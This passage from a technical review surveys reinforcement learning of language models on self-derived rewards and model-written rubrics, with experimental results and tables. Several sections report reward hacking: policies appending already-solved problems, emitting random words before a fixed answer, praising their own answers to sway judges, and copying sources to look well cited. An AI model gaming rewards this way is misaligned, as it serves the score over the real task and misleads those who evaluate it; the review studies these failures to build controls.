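Self-certainty did slightly worse on maths and clearly better on programming, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it encourages the policy to explain its reasoning in more detail. But much of the improvement in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B must come simply from learning to respond coherently. Before training, it solved only 0.2% of the GSM8K problems because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. After training with self-certainty, it solved 71.1%.

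The policy learned to exploit the reward when a fixed copy of the original model measured confidence. After about 100 updates, it began to append a second problem, already solved, to its answers. The fixed copy assigned very high confidence to this extra text, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy measured its own confidence.

### Early gains and later collapse

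With longer training, models can learn to exploit these rewards. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for matching the majority answer among 32 rollouts per problem. When the model trained on 17,398 difficult maths problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did with rewards based on correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400–600 updates, at roughly double the starting level, and then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing essentially random words followed by the same final answer for nearly every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because every rollout matches the majority.

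Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- Stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. One percent of the training set was enough.
- Take the votes once, from the original model, and keep those labels fixed.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing those with the largest majorities worked and required no answer key.

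Fixed labels stabilized this training, but a fixed confidence measure made Intuitor's training fail. This is probably because a fixed label rewards only one answer per problem, so the policy can't raise its reward by writing extra text. A fixed confidence measure scores everything the policy writes, so the policy has many more ways to exploit it.

He and colleagues compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence and varied the training settings. Nearly every run on the full training set eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings they found for majority voting led to collapse after about 1,000 updates. The rewards failed in different ways:

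| Reward | What happened to the outputs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote or self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole output | Answers became too short, because every extra word lowers the product of the probabilities |
| Low average uncertainty per word (two versions) | The policy repeated predictable text |

The size of the training set mattered more than the settings. With 600 updates in every run, majority voting was stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more. This helps explain why training on a small test set, as Zuo and colleagues did, can avoid collapse.

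Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes it to wrong labels, because removing them made training stable. But He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on two maths competitions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a possible explanation for both results. Updates for one problem also affect the others because they share the model's parameters. Removing the direction of change that the problems had in common prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Wrong labels may therefore do little harm on a few problems but can reinforce one another across thousands.

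Predicting a collapse is difficult. The forecasts in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* ranked runs by risk but were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. He et al. found that models that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from later training with correct answers. Using time to collapse to predict these gains requires an answer key, contrary to their claim, because they define the point of collapse by how often the rewards match those from correct answers.

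Choosing problems on which a large majority of samples agree is also less reliable outside maths. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting makes small models less accurate on most hard science problems, and that agreement among a few samples doesn't identify those problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. By contrast, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that safeguards based on confidence or smaller groups of rollouts still depend on the model's own distribution of answers.

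### Improvement under random and wrong rewards

The policy that improved after training on wrong majority answers raises the possibility that some gains have little to do with what a reward measures. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this directly by training models with rewards that were random or deliberately wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with three such rewards:

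- **Random:** each rollout gets 1 or 0 on the toss of a coin.
- **Inverted:** wrong answers get 1, and correct answers get 0.
- **Incorrect majority:** rollouts get 1 for matching a majority answer that is known to be wrong.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points in the original study, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A researcher who tested a new reward only on this model could therefore see a gain of 20 points from an uninformative reward. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

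*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations for the gains. One is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favors behaviors the model already has, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in code. Another is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise links the gains to memorized shortcuts inside Qwen models. The third explanation is that strong models in general can benefit, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved and the effect of GRPO's update limit seems too small to matter.

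The studies are hard to compare because they used different prompts and settings. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that one of them left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, which can change a Qwen model's starting score substantially. A model that starts with an artificially low score can improve just by learning the expected format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separated some of these influences. Two versions of a model trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards changed by different amounts, so the starting model matters. When the researchers replaced the maths questions with random text, the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem. They conclude that a prompt can bring out useful behavior, which some random updates then reinforce.

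### Controls for derived rewards

These results also apply to rubrics, because a policy trained on derived criteria may improve for reasons unrelated to the criteria. Each control below tests a different alternative explanation for the improvement.

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the rewards among the rollouts for each prompt | Any varying reward would have helped |
| Reward only the correct output format | The policy learned how to present its answers |
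| Repeat the experiment on another family of models | The gain depends on one family's habits |
| Test on problems written after the model's training data | The model remembered the answers |
| Report accuracy throughout a long run | The researchers stopped at a temporary peak |

Shuffling rewards within each group is a stricter control than the random numbers Sheng and colleagues used for RLCER, because it keeps the exact set of rewards and changes only which output gets which reward. Random rewards made RLCER's policy collapse, and Zhao and colleagues also saw a collapse with them, so a result from one model can't replace a control run on another.

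In their studies, Jia, Weir and Xie and their colleagues all trained Qwen models, so tests on a second model family are especially important. Their comparisons between rubrics and outcome rewards are more reliable than their total gains over the untrained model, because any benefit from training itself should appear in both runs. Zuo and colleagues tested other families, and their voting method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%. Memorized problems are less likely to explain this gain.

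### Comparison with written criteria

A numerical reward avoids the compute and biases of a judge. Majority voting adds almost no compute because GRPO already samples several rollouts per problem. Step scores take much more, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations if each step gets eight.

However, developers can't tell what a numerical reward encourages by reading it. Among He and colleagues' formulas for confidence, one rewarded brevity and two rewarded repetition, although they all seem to measure the same thing in different ways. A developer can delete a criterion such as "uses bullet points" from a rubric before training begins. With a confidence reward, the developer has to find the equivalent problem in the outputs, as Zhao and colleagues did when their policy started adding solved problems. Models can still exploit readable criteria, as Bai and colleagues found with their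 friendliness principle.

He and colleagues also compared a confidence reward with a simple written check. They trained small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The policy wrote a solution and was then prompted to judge whether it was correct. Using this judgment as the reward worked much better than rewarding confidence, probably because checking the arithmetic is far easier than finding the solution. But the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two wordings of the prompt, while a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both.

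The choice of reward also depends on the task. Step scores need a known answer. Majority voting needs answers that a program can match, and two good essays rarely match. A developer can compute confidence for any text, but an open-ended task has no answer key for checking whether a more confident policy also writes better.

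## Training experiments on open-ended tasks

In RLCER, Sheng and colleagues could check each proposed criterion against correct answers. A developer who trains a policy to give medical advice has no such check and needs another way to show that a criterion describes a better answer. Researchers have tried reference answers, comparisons between outputs, agreement among several proposed rubrics, and evidence from the web.

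### Reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues have a model write each rubric before training, using the question and a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. They built two sets of about 20,000 questions, one medical and one scientific, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The model labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge either checks the criteria one by one or reads the whole rubric and gives the output a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they report that Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than when a judge gave marks without a rubric.

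A smaller experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The table shows HealthBench scores after training, in percent.

| Basis of the judge's mark | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a good answer added about 8 points, and so did a rubric that a model wrote from the prompt alone. Together they added 12.

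A reference answer may support only a small part of the rubric. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The reference answer, a single sentence naming ethanol, confirms only the first of the seven criteria the model wrote. Another criterion requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the model copied from the question.

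Removing the pitfall criteria from the rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily anticipate a policy's most common mistakes. The model that wrote these rubrics hadn't read any of the policy's outputs.

In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) use reference answers to test principles that a model takes from its own attempts. The model answers a prompt, then reads the reference answer and proposes principles for improving its attempt, such as "directness". It revises the attempt once for each principle, without the reference answer in view. The method keeps the revision that is closest to the reference answer, and discards the prompt if no revision is closer than the first attempt. The researchers then fine-tune the model to write the first attempt, the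 principle and the revision in sequence, and repeat the process with new prompts.

After four rounds, win rates on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares pairs of answers, rose from 26.9% to 33.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 30.4% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on the revisions without the principles reached 31.8% and 37.8% respectively, so about three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on stating a principle. The test of closeness is also crude, because it measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A revision can therefore pass by adopting the reference answer's phrasing, or fail because it gives the same advice in different words.

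### How fixed criteria become outdated

Criteria written before training can become saturated, and they miss behavior that the policy develops later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes policies that learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". These lines often led the judge to rate the advice as relevant.

The paper illustrates the problem with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds that the milky substance dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks, although the researchers consider the first better.

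Their example also shows that a derived criterion can be wrong. A criterion that rewards the claim that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky would reward a mistake, because sulfur dioxide does too.

### Comparing current outputs with earlier ones

The researchers' method, OnlineRubrics, starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt and adds criteria before every update:

1. The current policy and a comparison model each write eight outputs. The comparison model is either the original model or the policy from the previous update.
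2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads one output from each, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It repeats this for all eight pairs.
3. A model merges overlapping criteria, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge scores the current outputs on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The method doesn't test the new criteria before using them. It also doesn't give o3-mini labels showing which output is better, so the model's judgement takes the place of the correct answer.

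The researchers justify adding criteria with a bound on how far the policy's update can be from the ideal one:

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\; \lVert w_{\text{missing}} \rVert_1$$

Here, g is the direction of an update under the true reward or the rubric, and the last term is the total weight of the true criteria that the rubric lacks. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10, adding one with a weight of 4 to the rubric reduces the last term to 6. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric is true. Adding a spurious criterion with a weight of 4 would instead raise the last term from 10 to 14.

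The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on everyday prompts and expert science prompts. The first three columns of results come from the everyday training and the last two from the expert training. The rubric scores use only human-written criteria. All figures are percentages.

| Criteria used in training | Everyday rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Expert rubric score | GPQA-Diamond |
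|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single outputs | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Human-written, plus pairs with the original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Human-written, plus pairs with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

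Derived criteria improved rubric scores by about 2 points over the human-written rubrics. The gain in AlpacaEval win rate was 8.6 points, but only 2.4 after an adjustment for the judge's preference for longer answers. The method may encourage longer answers because it adds criteria with positive weights, and a longer answer has more room to meet them.

On the rubric scores, comparing pairs of outputs was little better than reading single outputs, though it did better on the other tests. The single outputs came from the original model, while each pair included one from the current policy, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing outputs from the benefit of reading recent ones.

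### Keeping the criteria that separate outputs

Judging takes more computation as criteria are added during training, so a developer also needs a way to remove them. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) maintain a changing pool of criteria while training an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web and write long answers with citations. Each question has some permanent criteria. At every update, GPT-4.1 reads outputs from the model being trained and adds criteria for new strengths or faults, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The method then deletes any added criterion on which all outputs score the same and, from the rest, keeps those whose scores vary most.

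This rule keeps the criteria that affect the advantage, but it doesn't test whether they describe quality. The standard deviation is 0.5 if four of eight outputs meet a criterion, and 0.33 if seven do. A criterion about bullet points that half the outputs meet would therefore rank above a safety requirement that only one output violates.

Training without the changing pool lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened during training. Both versions did better than training with random rewards, an important comparison because the policy was a Qwen model. In another run, Qwen3-8B replaced the GPT models as both judge and writer of criteria. After 1,000 updates, the average score on four benchmarks had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. The method therefore doesn't require a stronger model, although it started with rubrics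 based on web searches and a policy already trained on GPT-5's examples.

### Training one model to answer and propose criteria

In EvoRubric, the policy learns to propose criteria as well as answer questions. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, use the same two roles as RLCER but have no correct answers to test the criteria. Their method handles each prompt as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
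2. It reads them and proposes four separate sets of up to ten criteria, covering qualities that the existing rubric misses.
3. A frozen copy of the original model checks each criterion and rejects any that are false, impossible to verify, redundant or trivial, or that reward length or formatting for its own sake.
4. A separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, scores all eight answers on the remaining criteria.
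5. The method rewards the policy for both its answers and its proposed criteria, then updates it.

For a question about storing insulin, the original rubric covered refrigeration, freezing and sunlight. One of the policy's answers mentioned that degludec, a long-acting insulin, keeps for up to 56 days at room temperature. The policy then proposed a criterion for giving the correct storage time for each type of insulin, with 56 days as an example. If the answer had contained the wrong number, the criterion might have repeated it.

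Each set of criteria earns a reward with three main parts:

$$R = v + v\,d + v\,\max(0,\rho)$$

Here, v is the share of the set's criteria that pass the frozen model's check, and d is the share of those on which the eight answers differ. The last part rewards agreement. Each set gives every answer a total score, and ρ is the correlation between these scores and the average scores from the other sets:

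$$\rho_m = \mathrm{corr}\big(s_m,\; \bar{s}_{\text{others}}\big)$$

Suppose a set contains five criteria, four pass the check, and three of those four separate the answers. If the correlation is 0.5, the reward is 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.8. The method subtracts points if the set is too long or gives most of its criteria the same weight.

A set can affect the rewards for answers only if its correlation exceeds 0.2. RLCER uses the same threshold, but here it applies to agreement with other rubrics. With eight answers, random scores would exceed the threshold roughly a third of the time. The method saves criteria only from the set with the highest agreement for the next time the prompt appears. It keeps at most ten per prompt and removes them once they become saturated. Answers also earn points from a fixed rubric that the model wrote before training.

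### Results and ablations

Guan and colleagues trained separate policies for medicine, writing and science, using 3,000 prompts for each. They compared EvoRubric with two other methods, one that used fixed rubrics written by a model and one in which a separate, untrained model of the same size proposed criteria during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, judged the results. The table shows averages over three runs.

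| Test | 8B, fixed rubrics | 8B, separate proposer | 8B, EvoRubric | 14B, fixed rubrics | 14B, separate proposer | 14B, EvoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 38.9 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| LLMEval-Med | 53.0 | 51.7 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| WritingBench | 65.1 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Creative Writing | 41.8 | 42.4 | 45.9 | 56.6 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
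| ResearchQA | 65.8 | 66.3 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| Average | 52.9 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 61.1 |

EvoRubric's average score was higher than the better baseline's by 3.09 points for the smaller model and 2.06 points for the larger one. The biggest gain was on HealthBench, whose prompts also supplied the medical training data. On LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test in Chinese, the gains were less than a point for both models, about as much as scores typically vary between training runs.

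The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time from the medical training of the smaller model.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Full method | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| No training on proposing criteria | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| No reward for separating answers | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| No reward for agreement | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| No saved criteria | 42.3 | 52.4 |
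| No check by the frozen model | 43.1 | 47.8 |

Every part of EvoRubric contributed on both tests. Learning to propose criteria accounts for 3.6 points of its 5.6-point lead over the separate proposer on HealthBench. Without the reward for separating answers, the policy did no better on HealthBench than with fixed rubrics. Removing the frozen model's check lowered the HealthBench score by only 2 points but left the LLMEval-Med score below its level before training, so a developer who used only HealthBench could have missed most of the decline.

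When GPT-4.1, a stronger proposer, proposed the criteria, the same policy still scored below EvoRubric, with 42.3 on HealthBench and 52.9 on LLMEval-Med. This supports training the proposer, although EvoRubric's lead on LLMEval-Med was again less than a point.

### Whether agreement detects shared errors

Agreement is useful when samples contain different mistakes but, like majority voting on maths problems, it can't expose a mistake that most of them share. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that ice is the best treatment for a burn. Four of its eight answers recommend ice, and the other four recommend cool running water. Three of its four sets of criteria reward ice, and one rewards water.

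The three ice sets each have a correlation of 1 with the average of the others, so they earn the full reward for agreement. The water set has a correlation of −1, so it earns nothing for agreement, and the method excludes it when scoring the answers. The frozen model could still reject the ice criteria, but it is a copy of the original policy and may make the same error.

An audit by Guan and colleagues provides some evidence about how well agreement filters out invalid criteria. Three people with experience of medical rubrics examined the saved criteria for 20 medical prompts after each pass through the training data. The table gives the percentage of criteria they judged invalid for the smaller model.

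| After pass | With the frozen model's check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 24.2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 39.1 |

The version without the check still selected criteria by agreement, but 75 of its 192 final criteria were invalid, including 30 that conflicted with medical facts. Agreement therefore didn't prevent errors from accumulating, and the paper states that consensus "does not establish correctness".

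These figures don't show how many of the errors the samples shared. The method compares each set's total score, so a false criterion can also survive because the rest of its set is sound. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to count how often independently written sets contain the same false criterion.

Asking the model whether a criterion was valid worked much better than relying on agreement, even though the checker had no more knowledge than the original policy. A model can evidently write a bad criterion and still recognize the problem when asked. But the check matched the human verdicts only 78.5% of the time, and invalid criteria became more common with each pass. Four of the eight invalid criteria that remained at the end were factual errors.

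The auditors also compared answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which policy had written them. EvoRubric beat the policy trained with the separate proposer of the same size on conciseness, by 27 prompts to 5, and on relevance, by 29 to 6, with ties on the rest. It won 20 and lost 19 on factual correctness, and won 10 and lost 14 on completeness. Its overall lead of 21 to 14 could easily be due to chance. The training seems to have made the answers more focused, but there is no sign that it made them more accurate.

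### Criteria that are too easy

Rewarding a policy for meeting its own criteria can teach it to write easy ones. EvoRubric counters this by scoring all eight answers on the same criteria and rewarding criteria that distinguish between them. The problem is harder in *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) because the policy writes a new rubric before every answer. These rubrics are therefore not derived from the policy's answers, but the safeguard is relevant to any self-written rubric.

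The reward combines how well the answer meets a reference rubric, how well it meets the policy's own rubric, and whether the output has the right format. To discourage a few trivial criteria, the format part also depends on the number of criteria n:

$$R_{\text{format}} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|n-10|}{5}\right)$$

One term in the reward gives the full amount to a rubric with ten criteria and nothing to one with five or fewer. When the researchers removed this term, the average number of criteria on EvalAgent, a test of open-ended tasks, fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of the test's requirements that the answers met fell from 50.1% to 45.6%. The researchers found that the policy had merged several requirements into each criterion, which made the reward less informative.

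Rewarding the number of criteria doesn't account for how easy they are, since ten trivial ones earn the full amount. Each answer is also scored against a different rubric, so one answer can outrank another in its group because its rubric is easier. The reference rubric limits this problem because it is the same for every answer.

The researchers also trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter policy without the reference rubric. It averaged 57.2 on three tests of following instructions, slightly more than the 56.8 averaged by the policy trained only on the reference rubric. But its rubrics were worse for judging other models' answers. A judge using them chose the better answer 68.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% using rubrics from the untrained model and 74.6% using rubrics from the policy trained only on the reference rubric. A self-written rubric can therefore help a policy plan its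 answer even if it is a poor standard of quality. The best results came after only about 90 updates, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer training.

### Evidence from outside the model

A model that searches for evidence before writing criteria can find information that may be missing from all of the policy's samples. In a test by Shao and colleagues, a model wrote fixed rubrics either from memory or after a web search. The policy averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks before training. After 500 updates, it averaged 55.6 with the rubrics from memory and 56.7, only about a point more, with those based on search.

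Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, make the search more extensive. For each question, a model searches for up to ten steps, collects relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes, and then turns them into about ten equally weighted criteria. GPT-5 does this in one version, while in another the policy writes the rubrics for the next round of its own training. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on 1,000 questions per round.

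| Source of rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| Existing benchmark rubrics | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| The policy, round 1 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| The policy, round 3 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

GPT-5's rubrics were better than the policy's own for the two research tests but worse for the two multiple-choice exams. Small differences mean little, because one policy's GPQA score varied between 51.0 and 54.3 when only the number of test questions changed. The experiment also didn't test the same model writing rubrics without searching, so it can't show how much the evidence from searching contributed.

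Searching didn't prevent factual errors either. For a question about preventing strokes, the policy's first rubric rewarded advice to take warfarin and a newer type of blood thinner together while switching between them, which conflicts with standard practice. Its second rubric left out this advice and gave correct doses for one of the newer drugs. Mei and colleagues credit the improvement to training, but a new search could also have caused it, and one example doesn't show how often such errors disappear.

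As a stress test, the researchers continued the cycle with a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Round | Reward from its own rubrics | Average on three research tests | Share of extreme rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 25% |

By the fourth round, the policy was writing coherent text that had little to do with the question, yet its reward was the highest so far. In the fifth round, all four outputs for a prompt became nearly identical, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped.

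The last column gives the share of rewards that were either 0 or at least 0.99. This share jumped in the third round, while the test scores still looked healthy, so the researchers could have used it to spot the problem a round early. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping when the share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value. They report that this rule also works for their 14-billion-parameter model, but by their own figures that model's share rose only from about 3% to 6%, which is too low to trigger it. They tested the rule only on runs that had already finished.

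## Comparisons of model-written and human-written criteria

When a policy trained on derived criteria gets worse, the cause could be the criteria, the judge or the training. Researchers can isolate the effect of the criteria by keeping the responses and the judge the same and changing only who writes the rubric.

### The gap between model and human rubrics

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 hard-to-judge pairs of responses from existing sets of human preferences. In many pairs, the worse response looks better because it is much longer, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Experts then wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria, without seeing the responses.

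Each judge compared the responses under three conditions: no rubric, a rubric it had written from the prompt, and the human rubric. The table shows how often, in percent, each judge chose the response people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
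| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse than guessing, which is plausible because the pairs were chosen to mislead. Its score rose 19 points when it used its own rubrics, but the other six judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from theirs. Human rubrics added about another 26 points on average, and this gap was nearly as large for the strongest judges as for the weakest. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, because the researchers selected difficult ones.

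How the judges apply the rubrics can't explain most of the gap. Two people judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with human rubrics, but 61% with Gemini's. When Gemini was the judge, it was right 83% of the time with human rubrics and 54% with its own.

In one case, a user asks how much 120,000 will earn over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors a response that assumes a rate of 3% over one that asks. The gap between the two kinds of rubric was especially large on safety prompts, where the right response is often a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash was right on 25.3% of these prompts with one method of writing rubrics and 91.3% with the human rubrics.

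### Missed and invented criteria

Zhang and colleagues also used a model to match model-written rubrics to human-written ones, criterion by criterion. The five rubric-writing methods they tested missed between 46% and 74% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria had no human equivalent, and the researchers call these hallucinated.

The label "hallucinated" overstates the problem. A sensible criterion counts as hallucinated if the experts left it out, and so does a broader version of one they included. Long lists also make a high rate unavoidable. One method wrote an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, so even if it had matched each of five human criteria exactly once, about two-thirds of its list would count as hallucinated. When another model rated how necessary each criterion was, it gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1%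 of the human ones. The audit of EvoRubric, in which people judged whether each criterion was valid, is a more direct test for invented criteria.

Extra criteria can lower a judge's accuracy even if they are sensible. With only two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, Gemini-3-Flash judged 75.4% of comparisons correctly. Two criteria are about 40% of a typical human rubric, and the model-written rubrics recovered roughly the same share, but accuracy with the model-written rubrics was only about 58%. Their additional criteria therefore seem to distract the judge from the requirements that decide the comparison.

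### Why more computation did not help

When the models wrote the rubrics, sampling 32 instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and left Gemini-3-Flash's at around 57%. Repeated revision changed the results by about a point at most. By contrast, raising the number of human-written criteria from two to eight improved Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

A formula from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, helps explain the difference. They derive an upper limit on the probability that a rubric picks the wrong response. For m equally weighted criteria, it is

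$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

Here μ is how strongly each criterion favors the better response on average, σ² is the variance of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. If the errors are independent, the last fraction equals m, so going from 5 criteria to 20 quadruples it. If ρ is 0.5, the fraction rises only from 1.67 to 1.90, and it never exceeds 2. Rubrics sampled from one model probably share blind spots, so more samples add little.

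The formula also requires μ to be positive. A criterion that rewards calculating with an invented interest rate favors the worse response, and adding more criteria like it makes the judge less accurate.

### What reading outputs adds

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool that helps people write criteria for grading model outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they report that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also helps them define their criteria, a pattern they call criteria drift. Someone writing a rubric for burn advice might think of specifying how long to cool the burn only after reading an answer that recommends ten seconds. Some criteria therefore depend on which outputs a person happens to see.

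In RubricBench, both the experts and the models wrote their criteria from the prompt alone. The researchers ran OpenRubrics, for instance, without the pairs of answers from which that method first extracts its criteria. The comparison is good evidence that models working from the prompt alone miss requirements that experts would include. It doesn't measure how well a model writes criteria after reading outputs, or how much reading them would have improved the experts' rubrics.

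Shen and colleagues directly tested the effect of reading outputs. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B each wrote rubrics and used them to judge pairs of responses. They wrote some rubrics from the prompt alone and others after reading eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pairs came from JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming, and PPE, which contains human preferences from everyday chats. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

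| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after reading responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined version | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone made the judges 10 to 16 points less accurate than having no rubric, whereas in RubricBench they helped a little. One likely reason is that RubricBench contains pairs on which judges already do badly without a rubric, so a rubric can reduce their accuracy less. The scoring also differs. Shen and colleagues judge each criterion separately and add up the decisions, so a vague rubric that both responses satisfy produces a tie.

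Having the model read responses before writing criteria improved accuracy by 9 to 24 points over having it write them from the prompt. This is the clearest evidence that outputs help a model write criteria. But in three of the four tests, the judge would still have done slightly better with no rubric.

The refined rubrics beat having no rubric in every test. When more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards near-duplicates and criteria that favor a weak model's responses over a strong model's. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and the method gives overlapping criteria less weight. Shen and colleagues warn that too much splitting can produce spurious criteria that describe stylistic quirks of the sampled responses.

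On JudgeBench, GPT-4o reached 72.4% accuracy with the refined rubrics when all the samples came from Gemini, but only 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o. Gemini's responses may have revealed correct answers that GPT-4o didn't know. A developer who derives criteria only from the policy's own outputs would therefore probably benefit less than the table suggests.

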